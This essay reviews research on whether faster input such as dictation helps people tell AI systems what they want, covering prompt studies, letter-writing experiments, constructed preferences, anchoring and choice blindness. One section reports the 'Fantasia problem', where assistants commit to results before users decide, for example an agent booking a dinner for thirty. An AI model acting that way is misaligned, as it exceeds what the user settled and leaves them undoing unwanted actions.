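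A person could not have typed those 208 bits, because nobody knew what they were until training found them. The word-problem training required 90,000 right-or-wrong verdicts, from four attempts at each of 7,500 problems in each of three passes. A person giving one verdict every five seconds would need 125 hours. A computer could give the verdicts because the answers were known in advance, which is seldom true of a person's wishes. Vergara-Browne and colleagues likewise count the length of the finished program and leave out the work of finding it. Both results therefore show how little a model has to change, which is only indirect evidence of how little a person has to say.

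Counts of training examples are a closer measure of human effort. Vergara-Browne and colleagues cite a 2023 finding that 1,000 examples can turn a model that only predicts text into one that follows instructions well. Morris and colleagues cite 2025 work that taught a model to reason with a thousand worked examples, and other work that needed only one example under certain settings. If each example is 200 words long, a thousand of them contain about a million bits, or 28 hours of fast typing. That is a lot for one user but very little for a company, which does it once for all its users.

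These experiments are limited evidence about wishes. Morris and colleagues acknowledge that Qwen may have seen similar problems during its original training, and a mathematics test has answers that everybody accepts. None of the experiments measured how many bits it takes to convey what one particular person wants.

### Shorter prompts and longer ones

Many users seem to be relying more on what the model can infer. Šekrst and Karlić (2026), in *How to Do Things with Prompts*, compared 1,000 English prompts from 2023 with 1,000 from 2025, all from ChatGPT conversations that users had shared publicly. Language models labelled the prompts, and the two linguists checked and corrected the labels. Among prompts that asked for a task, the share that named the action, such as "translate" or "summarise", fell from 62.9 to 48.0 per cent. Part of the fall comes from follow-up messages like "try again",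 which depend on earlier messages, but the share also fell among prompts that opened a conversation, from 67.6 to 55.4 per cent.

More people now paste in a text with no instruction, or write only a fragment. Šekrst and Karlić give the example of "translate this to English", which a user can shorten to "to English". This saves typing, and the omitted words carried hardly any information because a model that has just received a page of French can predict them. We would expect requests to get shorter like this if users had learned how much a model can fill in.

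The study can't show that individual users changed their habits, because ChatGPT gained many new users in those two years. Shared conversations may be unusually successful or amusing. The labels also record only whether the prompt names the action, so we don't know whether people left out more of the conditions they cared about, or whether they liked the results. A preliminary look at prompts from an online community that discusses prompting techniques suggested the opposite trend, with people spelling out more.

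*Being a Long Prompter*, a May 2026 post from the University of Washington's programming languages group (PLSE), defends writing long prompts. It argues that when programs get longer and prompts don't, the agent makes up the extra details. An agent asked for an application that shows the positions of Starlink satellites has to choose the whole visual design, and the author thinks it unfair to then criticise the model for an ugly one. A dozen words carry about 60 bits. In a program with 10,000 independent choices, they could settle 60, leaving the other 9,940 to the agent.

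That is harmless if the user really doesn't mind. The post distinguishes between details people don't care about, details they care about but couldn't be bothered to write down, and details they didn't realise they cared about. A faster channel helps with the second kind. For the third, the post recommends explaining the background and purpose of the work, so that the agent has something to go on when the prompt doesn't answer a question. This is good advice and takes little writing, because one sentence about purpose can inform hundreds of choices. The post also argues that excess detail usually does no harm, and that the greater danger is cutting requirements along with it.

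The post ends with an unedited example of a dictated prompt, nearly 700 words long, for a program that extracts subtitles from video. Typing it at average speed would take over 13 minutes, while saying it aloud at a narrator's pace would take a little over four, so the author's belief that typing would have led to cuts is plausible. Even so, the prompt leaves a great deal to the agent. The author explains how a new kind of subtitle affects the first and last steps of the existing process, admits to not remembering the steps in between, and asks the agent to read the code and work those out in the same way. Faster dictation would not have supplied the forgotten steps. The agent's first task is to write an engineering guide, usually more than 500 lines long, which the author corrects before any programming begins.

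## Do people express their wishes better when input is faster?

Between 1978 and 1982, John Gould and his colleagues at IBM ran experiments in which people wrote some letters by hand and spoke others. The researchers timed the work and collected ratings of the letters to see whether a faster method improved the message as well as saving time.

### Letters by pen and by voice

The first participants were new to dictation. After a few hours' practice they could dictate a one-page letter about as fast as they could write it, and outside raters judged the dictated and written letters about equally good. Gould's team then gave the same tasks to eight business executives who had dictated for years. The executives dictated 20 to 65 per cent faster than they wrote, although the top speed of speech is 500 per cent faster than that of handwriting. They dictated routine letters about 20 per cent faster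 than the novices but complex letters no faster, so practice evidently helped most when a letter needed little thought.

Planning took about two-thirds of the total time whether people wrote or dictated. Suppose a letter takes nine minutes by hand, six for planning and three for writing. If planning always takes six minutes, a method that puts words on paper instantly makes the whole job 1.5 times as fast (9/6). Speech that is 500 per cent faster than the pen cuts the writing to half a minute, which makes the job about 1.4 times as fast (9/6.5), close to the middle of the executives' range.

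But planning time isn't fixed. In the 1982 experiments, twelve people composed letters by writing and by speaking, which Gould distinguished from dictating to a typist. Speaking took 35 to 75 per cent as long as writing, and planning still took two-thirds of the total, however complex the letter. At those rates, planning the nine-minute letter would take between about two and four and a half minutes instead of six. Faster output therefore shortened planning too, so 1.5 is not a firm limit on the speedup. Planning can't stay at two-thirds of the total as output time approaches zero, though, because planning time would then approach zero too.

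People writing with a pen may spend some of their planning time holding the next sentence in mind or recovering a lost train of thought, which a faster method would make unnecessary. They may also think less carefully when they speak. Raters found the spoken and written letters about equally effective, so speaking saved time without obviously making the letters better or worse. But these ratings are a rough measure of how well people expressed their wishes, since a reader can find a letter effective without knowing that its author forgot to mention something.

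In *How Authors Think about Their Writing, Dictating, and Speaking*, Gould and Boies (1978) asked people who had just learned to dictate to rate each of their letters three times: on finishing it, after correcting the typist's copy, and two weeks later. At first they thought their written letters were better than their dictated ones. Later they rated the two as equal, and so did the recipients. This is a reason to be wary of people's opinions of an input method, good or bad, just after they use it.

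Gould's team also considered a machine that would display an author's words as they spoke. Speech recognition was not yet good enough, so the team simulated it in *Composing letters with a simulated listening typewriter*, sometimes with a vocabulary of only 1,000 words. Even on first use, some versions were at least as good as handwriting or dictation.

### Composing and copying

Another way to estimate thinking time is to compare composing a text with copying one. In a 1999 study by Karat and colleagues, computer users typed 32.5 words per minute when copying and 19 when composing, so composing took about 1.3 seconds longer per word. If thinking took only those 1.3 seconds, instant typing would make composing 2.4 times as fast. That figure is probably too high, because copying includes time spent reading the original, which makes the 1.3-second difference smaller than the actual thinking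 time.

Speech did badly in the same study because the software made many mistakes. According to Human Factors International's *Cool stuff and UX resources*, people dictated to computers at about 105 words per minute, but correcting errors cut this to 25 when they were copying text. New users managed 14 words per minute when copying and 8 when composing, less than half their typing speed.

Speech recognition has since improved a lot. In *Comparing Smartphone Speech Recognition and Touchscreen Typing for Composition and Transcription*, Foley, Casiez and Vogel (2020) asked 28 people to make up sentences on a phone from sets of three pictures, such as a boy, a boat and a cat. On a later day, the same people copied sentences from the first session. They did both tasks by typing and by speaking.

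| Average time per sentence | Typed | Spoken |
|---|---|---|
| Copying, total | 16.9 s | 9.3 s |
| Composing, total | 29.2 s | 20.8 s |
| Composing, before the first input | 5.3 s | 11.0 s |
| Composing, from first to last input | 23.9 s | 8.2 s |

Speaking more than tripled the rate of entering words, but it cut the total time by only 29 per cent when people composed sentences, compared with 45 per cent when they copied them. The spoken total includes a delay of about 1.7 seconds before the recogniser displayed any words. People could work out a sentence while typing it, but had to work out most of it before they began speaking.

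With either method, composing took about 12 seconds longer than copying. Thinking seems to have taken a fixed amount of time, rather than the fixed share of the time that Gould found, so we can't assume that a faster channel always shortens thinking. The difference may be because a sentence about a boy, a boat and a cat takes a certain time to think of, while someone writing a letter can choose how thoroughly to think it through.

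In Foley and colleagues' experiment, 27 participants preferred speech for copying, but only 12 preferred it for composing, while 14 preferred typing. Some said that speaking took more mental effort because they had to plan the sentence first, and several felt more creative when typing, though the experiment didn't test either claim.

Short messages need less thought than long ones. Vertanen and Kristensson (2014), in *Complementing Text Entry Evaluations with a Composition Task*, found that people recruited online were only modestly slower at inventing short messages than at copying them. But these people could usually write whatever came to mind, and nobody was going to act on what they wrote.

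*The Inviscid Text Entry Rate and its Application as a Grand Goal* (Kristensson and Vertanen, 2014) estimates how fast an input method must be before it stops holding the writer back. Using an indirect measure, it puts the average at 67 words per minute, or about 5.6 bits per second at one bit per character. An average typist, at 51 words per minute, is a little slower than this, most methods of typing on a phone are much slower, and fluent speech is much faster. If the estimate is roughly right, people can already exceed this rate by talking, and an even faster channel would add little for someone composing one message at a time.

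### Speaking to an AI

The largest direct comparison of spoken and typed prompts is *Say What?* (Riegel, Pădurean and colleagues, 2026), which studied 919 students in a programming course at the University of Auckland. For each short program, students saw examples of what it should do, worked out the rule, and described it in ordinary language to a language model, which wrote the code. They could type the description, or speak it and edit the transcript before sending it. The researchers then ran the code to check whether it worked.

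| Program | Typed | Spoken, unedited | Spoken, then edited |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count negative numbers: worked first time | 52% | 35% | 38% |
| Average length of first prompt | 183 characters | 221 | 205 |
| Add up even numbers: worked first time | 58% | 38% | 50% |
| Average length of first prompt | 193 characters | 206 | 197 |
| Find the last zero: worked first time | 36% | 31% | 26% |
| Average length of first prompt | 227 characters | 273 | 272 |

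Unedited spoken prompts were 7 to 21 per cent longer than typed ones, but did worse on the first two problems. On the third, the differences could easily be due to chance. Riegel and colleagues found no significant difference between edited spoken prompts and typed ones, and suggest that editing may close the gap. That's possible, but only 26 to 35 students per problem edited a spoken prompt, too few to show that the two methods are equally good. Nearly everyone eventually got a working program, usually within two or three messages, so a poor first prompt was only a small setback.

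Few students chose to speak. Of the 919, 813 only typed, 44 only spoke and 62 tried both. Among those 62, whether a student had just spoken or typed didn't reliably predict which they would do next, so trying speech doesn't seem to have put them off. Students' reasons for preferring to type included noisy rooms, missing microphones and a worry that the software would misunderstand their accent. Many also found it easier to think while typing. One wrote, "I am not bottlenecked by my typing speed, but rather, my thought speed", and explained that typing let them change earlier parts of a sentence. But another student, when speaking, thought harder about what the program needed to do.

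Because students chose their own method, those who spoke may have differed from the others in ability or English proficiency. The programs were short, so students had little to leave out of their prompts, and the exercise supplied the goal. The study is therefore good evidence that speaking doesn't automatically produce better prompts, but weak evidence about long requests that only the user can judge.

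Transcripts can also be harder for a model to understand. In *Should We Type or Talk to LLM Agents?*, Hu, Segura and colleagues (2026) gave five models with roughly 7 to 14 billion parameters standard test questions in mathematics, programming and other subjects, along with versions altered to imitate typing errors or speech. Compared with the clean questions, typing errors lowered accuracy by an average of 3.0 per cent, a conversational rewording with "um" and false starts by 7.4 per cent, and a more polished spoken style by 4.1 per cent. Deleting the "ums" afterwards didn't help, so the rest of the rewording must have caused much of the drop.

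By far the largest loss, 24.1 per cent, came from condensing the spoken version into a concise question, as some dictation software does. Some condensed questions no longer meant the same thing. When Hu and colleagues kept only those that a language model judged equivalent to the original, the loss was still 14.9 per cent. The conversational questions averaged 69 words, compared with 41 for the originals and 26 for the condensed versions. For these models, a rambling question caused a much smaller loss than an overly short one, which gives some support to the worry that people shorten their requests too much. But software shortened these questions, and a person might have chosen better what to keep.

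Experiments on small models can show which kinds of input are harder to understand, and perhaps why, but not how much accuracy a leading model would lose. Hu and colleagues warn against reading their figures that way. When they let one model reason before answering, it recovered from nearly all the typing errors, but its losses on spoken wording barely changed, and its loss on condensed questions grew from 27.0 to 33.5 percentage points. That test used one model and 164 questions. A language model wrote all the "speech", so the experiments include no real speakers or real recognition errors.

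*Do What I Say* (2026) fills part of this gap by testing two models that accept sound directly on recordings of people reading prompts in 11 languages. On tasks with a written answer, the models did better when they received the same prompts as text. Short and informal prompts did worst, while formal and detailed ones generally did well. In both of these studies, the spoken and typed prompts were meant to ask for the same thing, so the results show how speech can make a request harder for a model to understand. Speech would do better only if people said something useful that they wouldn't have typed.

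### What people leave out when typing is slow

Many programmers who dictate their prompts believe they express their wishes better when input is faster. UW PLSE's case for long prompts rests partly on this belief, and the post adds that even hesitation can be useful, because going back and forth over a choice shows which way the speaker leans. Phoenix, in *Voice-to-Agent Pipeline*, says that a detailed plan might take two or three minutes to type but thirty seconds to say, and that the effort of typing encourages terse instructions, which produce worse results. kjetiljd, in *Talk to your agent*, recommends typing short instructions and speaking long ones, since people naturally give the model more information when input takes less effort. The makers of coding agents have begun to support dictation. Anthropic's *Voice dictation* explains how users of its coding agent, Claude Code, can mix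 speech and typing in a single message.

These writers know their own work well, but none of them gives a measured comparison, and the participants in Gould and Boies's study were also confident about which of their letters were better. Still, the writers' view doesn't really conflict with the Auckland results. A student who needs 200 characters to describe a program saves perhaps half a minute by speaking, while a programmer with 700 words to say can save ten minutes and is much more likely to cut the request short when typing. One of the students typed everything but expected to use speech for more complicated tasks.

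Survey researchers have better evidence that people say more when they speak, because they randomly assigned how people answered and asked for opinions that only the respondent could supply. IZA's *We need to talk* summarises trials by Galasso, Nannicini and Nozza with 7,766 answers to open questions about AI, public policy and international relations. Spoken answers were longer, with simpler vocabulary and more personal reflections. The researchers also used language models to rate how informative the answers were, and the spoken ones scored higher.

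*Information content in text and voice response formats for open-ended survey questions* found a smaller benefit in a randomised American survey. Spoken answers were again longer, but only slightly more informative by a measure based on how unpredictable the text was. The conference abstract *Open-Ended Survey Questions*, which seems to describe an earlier stage of the same work, reports mixed results on information content and expresses doubt that recorded answers are a "secret weapon" for learning what people want. People who speak more seem to convey a little more, but much less than the extra length would suggest.

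Speaking instead of typing may also change what people say. *New avenues in survey data collection* reports an experiment in which 2,402 smartphone users answered political questions by text or voice. The typed answers seemed deliberate and the spoken ones spontaneous, and the two sets differed in tone and topic. If someone's spoken request differs from the one they would have typed, it isn't obvious which is closer to what they want. A spontaneous answer may reveal a concern that editing would have removed, or it may be a passing thought that the speaker would have been right to delete.

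One way to test whether slow typing makes people leave things out is to slow it further. Medimorec (2017) did this in *On the Effects of Disfluency in Complex Cognitive Tasks* by having some students type essays with one hand. In the first experiment, this raised the average gap between keystrokes from 171 to 298 milliseconds, but the one-handed essays were not reliably shorter (599 words against 641). Their vocabulary was also more varied and less common. Another 200 participants wrote essays, some on a keyboard with a short built-in delay, and the delay had the same effect on vocabulary. Medimorec thinks slower typing leaves more time for a less obvious word to come to mind.

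That is limited evidence in favour of a slower channel. The students in the first experiment had fifty minutes and a target of 500 words, so they had little reason to cut anything, and richer vocabulary doesn't mean that an essay says more of what its author intended. Medimorec also cites work in which people wrote by hand in unfamiliar lettering and produced worse essays, perhaps because forming the letters took up attention they needed for the content. An awkward input method may therefore do harm even when a slow one doesn't, and any new interface will be awkward at first, however fast it is.

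### What a decisive test would measure

None of these studies randomly assigned people to faster or slower input and then had a capable AI act on the participants' own wishes. A better test would recruit people who have a real job for an agent, such as arranging a family dinner, and randomly assign them to speak, type normally, or type with a short delay after each key. Delayed and normal typing would differ in little except speed. Half of each group would also get ten extra minutes to think before starting, so researchers could compare the benefit of faster input with the benefit of more thought. A human typist would correct the transcripts without shortening them, and the same AI would carry out every request.

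Researchers would then measure how well the results suited the people who requested them, both immediately and two weeks later. To find out what people had left out, the researchers should use a long checklist afterwards, because asking for a list of conditions beforehand might remind people of things they would otherwise have forgotten. For each missing condition that mattered, participants would say whether they had thought of it while composing the request. Only conditions they had thought of but not bothered to send would suggest that slow input was the problem.

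## Do people have settled wishes before they are asked?

A woman who requests a family dinner and then goes through a long checklist about it will probably find questions she never considered, such as whether to invite her father's old colleagues. Even if she answers at once, she may have made up the answer on the spot, rather than already having it in mind and lacking only a fast enough way to convey it. A different question might have led her to a different answer. Psychologists call this a *constructed preference*, one that forms when a person is asked and depends on how they are asked.

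### Choosing one bet and pricing the other higher

One bet offers a 99 per cent chance of winning $4 and a 1 per cent chance of losing $1. Another offers a 33 per cent chance of winning $16 and a 67 per cent chance of losing $2. Both are worth about $3.95 on average. Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971), in *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*, asked 173 students to choose between a safe bet and a long shot in several such pairs. About an hour later, the students named the lowest price at which they would sell each bet.

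People who prefer a bet should also want more money for it. But when these students had chosen the safe bet, they put a higher price on the long shot 83 per cent of the time, and 127 of them did so in every such case. When they had chosen the long shot, they put a higher price on the safe bet only 6 per cent of the time. Carelessness would be unlikely to produce such a lopsided pattern. The students were not indifferent between the bets either, since they rated their preferences as equally strong whether or not they later reversed them.

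Lichtenstein and Slovic think that people price a bet by starting from the amount they could win and adjusting downwards for the odds and the possible loss. People choosing between two bets have no such starting point, so the amount to win matters less. The prices fit this account, since students on average asked $3.56 more than the long shots were worth and 7 cents less than the safe bets were worth. When 66 other students named buying prices instead of selling prices, they no longer overpriced the long shots on average, and the rates of the two kinds of reversal moved closer together, to 51 and 27 per cent.

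Real money didn't remove the effect. Fourteen students made each choice and named each price three times, with reminders of their earlier answers, and then played the bets for up to $8. When they had chosen the safe bet, they priced the long shot higher 56 per cent of the time, but when they had chosen the long shot, they priced the safe bet higher only 11 per cent of the time. One student preferred the safe bet all three times, but in the last round priced it at 400 points and the long shot at 550. He told Lichtenstein in an interview that he was satisfied with his answers. If he acted on these answers, someone could sell him the long shot for 550 points, swap it for the safe bet, and buy that back for 400, leaving him with no bet and 150 points fewer.

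If one agent asked this student which bet he preferred and another asked what each bet was worth to him, both would get clear answers, but the first would buy him the safe bet and the second would buy him the long shot. Both agents would have heard him correctly, and a faster channel would only have delivered his answers sooner.

### Prices from a social security number

An irrelevant number can also influence what people say they want. In *Coherent Arbitrariness* (Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec, 2003), 55 business students saw six products, including a cordless keyboard, wine and chocolates. They first said whether they would buy each one for a price equal to the last two digits of their social security number. Then they stated the most they would pay, knowing they might have to buy one of the products. The fifth of students with the highest digits offered $56 on average for the keyboard,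 and the fifth with the lowest digits offered $16. Yet over 95 per cent valued the keyboard more than a cordless trackball. The students seemed to know which they preferred, but not how much either was worth to them.

Ariely and colleagues suggest that people start with a range of acceptable prices. Suppose someone would pay between $5 and $30 for an ordinary wine, and a shop assistant asks whether she would pay $25. Because $25 falls within her range, almost anything can sway her answer. If she says yes, she has to value a better wine at more than $25 to be consistent. Her later answers then look as if they came from preferences she had always had. An AI system that checks a user's answers for consistency could therefore find no problem, even if a chance remark had determined the first one.

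Sometimes people may not even know whether they want something. In *Tom Sawyer and the Construction of Value*, Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec report three studies in which some people had no prior sense of whether an experience was good or bad, even after sampling it.

Attempts to repeat the pricing experiments have had mixed results. Yoon, Fong and Dimoka (2019), in *The robustness of anchoring effects on preferential judgments*, write that a Swedish replication found the effect for five of six products, while an American one with 78 students found it for none. A third team failed to reproduce one of the original experiments on unpleasant experiences. Yoon and colleagues found the effect in their own experiments with 392 students.

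*Anchoring in Economics*, by Li, Maniadis and Sedikides, combined 53 studies and found an average correlation of 0.27 between the suggested number, or *anchor*, and the price people stated. The average was 0.21 for openly random anchors, compared with 0.32 to 0.52 for the six products in the original study. Squaring these correlations shows that a typical random anchor accounts for about 4 per cent of the variation in people's prices, compared with 10 to 27 per cent in the original study. *Fifty Years of Anchoring Effects*, which covers 2,601 results on judgements of many kinds, reports a large average effect, but a smaller one, or none, when the anchor is random or people have a reason to be accurate. So the threefold difference in keyboard prices is probably an extreme case, and most people probably have a more settled idea of what they would pay than the experiment suggests.

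But an AI's suggestion, unlike a random number, can be informative. In the studies that Li and colleagues combined, anchors with some relevance to the product had an average correlation of 0.42 with the prices people gave. Some of that influence is reasonable, because people can learn something about the product from a relevant price. If an AI proposes a dinner for thirty, the woman may learn that families often celebrate an eightieth birthday on that scale. She may also move towards thirty because it was the first number she saw, and neither she nor the AI can easily tell how much of the change comes from learning.

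### Reasons for choices that people did not make

An AI might try to avoid these problems by asking people to explain their choices. Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005), in *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, give a reason to doubt those explanations. They showed 120 people 15 pairs of photographs and asked which face in each pair was more attractive. For three of the pairs, the experimenter used a card trick to hand over the rejected photograph and asked the person to explain the choice. People noticed 13 per cent of the swaps at once, and no more than 26 per cent when swaps they reported in a later interview are included. Some justified their choice by features that only the rejected face had. Johansson and colleagues call this effect *choice blindness*.

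Many people may have noticed the swap and kept quiet. *Restoring sight in choice blindness* (2025) describes an experiment in which 41 people chose between colour photographs on a screen and then had five seconds to look at the one they had supposedly chosen. They objected to 56 per cent of the swaps at the time. When the experimenters explained the trick and asked which pictures had been wrong, participants identified most of the others, bringing the total to 92 per cent. Their pupils had also widened at swaps they didn't mention. Ten people never objected, and nine of those said they had thought the wrong pictures were part of the experiment. *Social cues for experimenter incompetence influence choice blindness* (Marchant, Navarrete and colleagues, 2025) presents three other experiments, in which people reported more swaps when the experimenter seemed unreliable, so trust probably keeps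 some of them silent.

People do seem to miss some swaps. When the Tübingen researchers repeated their screen experiment with black-and-white faces, the 23 participants failed to mention about a quarter of the swaps at the time or to identify them later. But the original figure of 13 per cent probably greatly understates how aware people are of their own choices.

Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, tried the same trick on a task that companies use to train AI systems. Fifty people compared pairs of AI answers, chose the better one and explained why. In 200 cases, the explanation page showed the answer they had rejected, and they reported only 9 per cent of these swaps. One participant chose an answer that linked Lucifer's title of "morning star" to the planet Venus. When shown the rejected answer, which called Lucifer himself a planet, the participant praised it as specific and accurate.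 Forty per cent of the participants showed some awareness of the swaps, but Wu points out that training records what raters report, so swaps they notice but don't report have no effect on it.

Wu concludes that the preferences used to train AI are partly a product of how researchers ask for them. That may be true, but this experiment is only indirect evidence, because participants had already recorded their choices before the swap and nobody swaps the answers in ordinary rating work. It is better evidence that a fluent explanation can be an unreliable account of why someone made a choice. If so, an AI that receives longer explanations through a faster channel may learn less about the person's wishes than the length of those explanations suggests.

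### Preferences that people discover

The economist Charles Plott proposed a different reading of such results in 1996. His *discovered preference hypothesis* holds that people do have stable preferences but need practice, feedback and real consequences to discover them. On this view, many laboratory experiments test people on their first attempt at an unfamiliar task, and their answers would become stable if they repeated it under realistic conditions. However, Plott and David Grether had set out in 1979 to show that preference reversals came from faults in the experiments, and they found the same reversals with real money at stake.

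Experience with gambling doesn't seem to remove preference reversals either. Lichtenstein and Slovic, in *Response-Induced Reversals of Preference in Gambling*, found the same pattern among casino patrons in Las Vegas. Ariely and colleagues played an unpleasant tone to 132 people through headphones and asked whether they would listen to it again for 10 cents or, in another group, for 50. Everyone then named the lowest payment they would accept for further tones, and heard a tone only if the payment offered met their price. The 50-cent group asked for 60 cents on average and the 10-cent group for 40. Both groups wanted more for longer tones, and the gap between them didn't close over nine rounds. These people knew what they were pricing and experienced the results of their decisions, which should have helped them discover their preferences. But the failed replication of work on unpleasant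 experiences makes this weaker evidence against Plott than it first appears.

People are also unlikely to construct all their wishes when asked. Someone who has ordered the same coffee every morning for years won't start wanting tea because of how the waiter phrases the question. The hypothesis fits best when a person has made the same choice many times and seen how it turned out, such as choosing an aisle seat on a plane or a layout for code. In these cases the wish exists before the request, and the person can lose something by not having time to state it. But an AI could also learn these wishes most easily from past requests, so a faster channel would help mainly the first few times.

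Constructed preference fits better when a request is new or rare, involves trade-offs between unlike things, or has results that come too late to learn from. For example, hardly anyone plans enough eightieth birthdays to learn from experience what they like. Changing careers and designing an unfamiliar kind of app are similar. For tasks like these, even a person with plenty of time and a perfect interface may have no complete answer to give.

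Many requests combine settled and unsettled wishes. The woman has known for years that her father can't manage stairs, and she will say so if anyone asks. She hasn't decided how many guests to invite, and her answer may depend on whether she first thinks of the cost, her father's hearing in a noisy room, or the cousins who would be offended if left out.

### When the assistant acts too early

AI assistants often treat a prompt as if the user had already decided what they want. Jo, De Simone and colleagues (2026), in *Position: Alignment has a Fantasia Problem*, argue that this is an alignment failure in its own right. They name it after Disney's *Fantasia*, in which Mickey Mouse enchants a broom to fetch water and falls asleep, and the broom keeps going until the room floods.

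People often begin with a vague goal and make it concrete by thinking, sketching and trying things out. Someone who asks for an essay may still be working out what to argue, but the assistant settles the structure, tone and argument by returning a polished essay. Jo and colleagues blame this partly on users, who prefer quick results to planning and may expect the AI to fill in whatever they haven't thought through. They also blame training that favours a complete answer to a single prompt, and interfaces built around one text box, which encourage people to make a request before thinking about what help they need.

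They describe three ways this can go wrong. *Premature execution* means carrying out a request before the user has worked out what they want, as when an agent books a room for thirty while the woman is still wondering about five. *False satisfaction* occurs when a result pleases the user at first but works against their longer-term goals. A student may be glad to have a solved problem set and discover only in the exam that they can't do the problems. *Anchoring* here means that an early output shapes the user's later thinking so strongly that they don't explore alternatives that might be better.

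Jo and colleagues also suggest how to measure each failure. For premature execution, they add up the following quantity over all the turns of a conversation:

e × (1 − c) × B.

Here, e is how firmly the assistant commits to a particular result and c is how clear the user's goal is at that point, both on a scale from 0 to 1. B is the amount of revision that follows. Suppose an agent makes a firm booking (e = 1) while the user's goal is still unclear (c = 0.2), and the user then spends 50 minutes changing it. The score is 1 × (1 − 0.2) × 50 = 40. If the goal had been fully clear (c = 1), the score would have been zero, however long the changes took.

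The measure of false satisfaction is how far the user's satisfaction falls between the end of the conversation and some later date. Gould and Boies similarly asked people to rate their dictated letters again after two weeks, although the ratings rose. The measure of anchoring is how closely the final result resembles the assistant's earlier outputs. This measure is harder to interpret, because a user who accepts the first draft may be anchored or may just have received a good draft.

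Jo and colleagues rely on earlier research and a small qualitative comparison, so they don't show how common these failures are. They tried two research systems designed to work with users over several turns. One often produced finished work before the user had made the important decisions, and the other tended to ask generic questions that delayed useful help.

Jo and colleagues distinguish two views of intent. Much machine learning research treats intent as "latent but stable", meaning that the user knows what they want but hasn't fully said it. The system has to recover the rest, for example by asking clarifying questions. Researchers who study how people use computers more often treat intent as something people build as they explore and compare. On the first view, the best assistant identifies the intent with the least effort from the user. On the second, even an assistant that guesses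 well can't identify the intent while the user is still building it, so it has to leave some decisions open. Jo and colleagues therefore want assistants to estimate how far the user has got. Someone still framing an essay would receive questions or a few possible angles, and someone with a full outline would receive a draft.

Jo and colleagues argue that learning to write better prompts won't help users much when they don't yet know what kind of help they need. Some may object that people like fast answers that take little effort, and that an assistant is paternalistic if it withholds a draft for the user's own good. Jo and colleagues acknowledge this tension and leave the right balance open. The balance might sensibly depend on how serious a mistake would be. An unwanted essay draft wastes a few minutes, whereas thirty unwanted invitations sent by an agent are awkward to undo. Jo and colleagues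 make a similar point about agents that send emails or spend money.

### A faster channel for an unfinished wish

Treating intent as a message to transmit assumes that the message exists. Cao's model of human feedback starts from a definite wish U, but there is no U for the part of a request that the person hasn't decided. The woman can still type "thirty", and the AI will receive it without error, but "thirty" is her first guess. A faster channel would deliver that guess sooner, but it couldn't remove irrelevant influences on it, like the effect of the social security numbers on the keyboard prices.

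A defender of bandwidth can reply that people often find out what they want by reacting to something, so faster exchanges would help them form the wish as well as express it. *Who Validates the Validators?* (2024) supports the first half of this reply. Shankar and colleagues watched nine people who build software with language models grade a model's outputs. The participants needed criteria to grade, but grading led them to refine those criteria, some of which depended on the particular outputs they had seen. Shankar and colleagues call this *criteria drift*. If people discover some criteria only by looking at results, they can't write a complete list in advance, however fast they write.

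The second half of the reply depends on how long each step takes. Suppose an AI takes a minute to draft four plans for the dinner, the woman spends five minutes reading and thinking about them, and she then types "the second, but somewhere nearer" in 15 seconds. Sending her comment instantly would shorten this 375-second round by 4 per cent, while drafting the plans instantly would shorten it by 16 per cent. Her choice of one of four plans conveys at most two bits, and the rest of her comment adds only a couple of dozen more. Most of the information goes from the AI to her, and people can already read several times as fast as they type. Faster input would matter more to people who make long comments on every draft, such as the programmers who dictate their prompts. But drafts are useful partly because they let people respond to a lot of detail in few words.

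Quick drafts also make anchoring more likely, and the first draft may have the most influence. In another of their experiments, Ariely and colleagues played three different unpleasant sounds to 44 students. Half of the students considered payments of 10, 50 and 90 cents, one before pricing each sound, and the other half considered the same payments in reverse order. By the third sound, both groups had seen all three figures, but the students who had started at 90 cents asked for 63 cents on average, while those who had started at 10 cents asked for 45, even though the most recent figure should have had the opposite effect. The experiment was small, and pricing a sound is very different from planning a party. But if drafts work in a similar way, a user who makes ten quick revisions may end up with a polished version of the AI's first idea.

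An assistant could reduce this risk by starting with plans that differ widely, such as a hall for thirty and a meal at home for five, or by asking the user to write down a few thoughts before it shows any plan. Researchers could measure the effect by randomly showing people either the large party or the small one first, then letting everyone revise as often as they liked. If the two groups settled on different numbers of guests, and were equally happy with them two weeks later, the first plan would have created part of the wish. Faster input would get both groups to their answers sooner, but there is no obvious reason it would bring the answers closer together.

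## What can be learned from inconsistent answers?

An AI helping to plan the birthday dinner may get conflicting answers. The woman might choose a garden restaurant when asked on Monday and a hotel when asked on Thursday. She might choose the garden but offer to pay more for the hotel, like the students who chose one bet and put a higher price on the other. Or she might want the garden while her brother wants the hotel. In each case the tally is one vote for each restaurant, but collecting more votes would help in only some of them.

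### Asking the same person again

*Retest consistency* is how often a person gives the same answer when asked the same question later. *On The Stability of Moral Preferences* (Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues, 2024) measured something close to it by asking people which of two fictional patients should receive the only available kidney. The patients differed in details such as the years of life they stood to gain and the time they had waited. People took part in up to ten sessions over two weeks, and six pairs of patients appeared in every session with their details in a new order.

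In the larger of two studies, 52 people answered enough questions to be included. They made their usual choice over 99 per cent of the time when nearly everyone agreed on the right patient, and 86 to 88 per cent of the time on three controversial pairs of patients. The paper's abstract says that people changed 10 to 18 per cent of their answers to controversial questions, but its figures for individual pairs imply between 10 and 14 per cent.

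Careless clicking probably explains little of this. Participants had to confirm each choice, and they went back to change it less than 2 per cent of the time. They also took longer over answers that departed from their usual choice. They were least consistent when the two patients were nearly equal according to the priorities Boerstler and colleagues inferred from their other answers, so many of the inconsistent answers seem to have been close calls.

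Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, repeated the exercise with 404 people who completed at least three sessions. On average, people changed between 6 and 20 per cent of their answers, and they changed more when a pair involved more trade-offs. Some people relied on fewer and fewer of the patients' details as the sessions went on. They may have been tired, or they may have worked out what mattered to them. An AI should follow their earlier answers in the first case and their later ones in the second, but it can't tell the two apart from the choices alone. These changes also made people harder to predict. For one kind of model, trained separately on each person's answers, the error rate was 16 percentage points higher for the least stable group than for the most stable.

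Interviews about the same kind of decision show why a changed answer can be an improvement. In *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?* (2025), four people changed their minds about whether a detail was relevant while reasoning about it, two of them when the interviewer asked why a patient's dependants should count. Others said they needed more information about the patients. Someone who guesses differently at the missing details on different days may give different answers without changing any preference.

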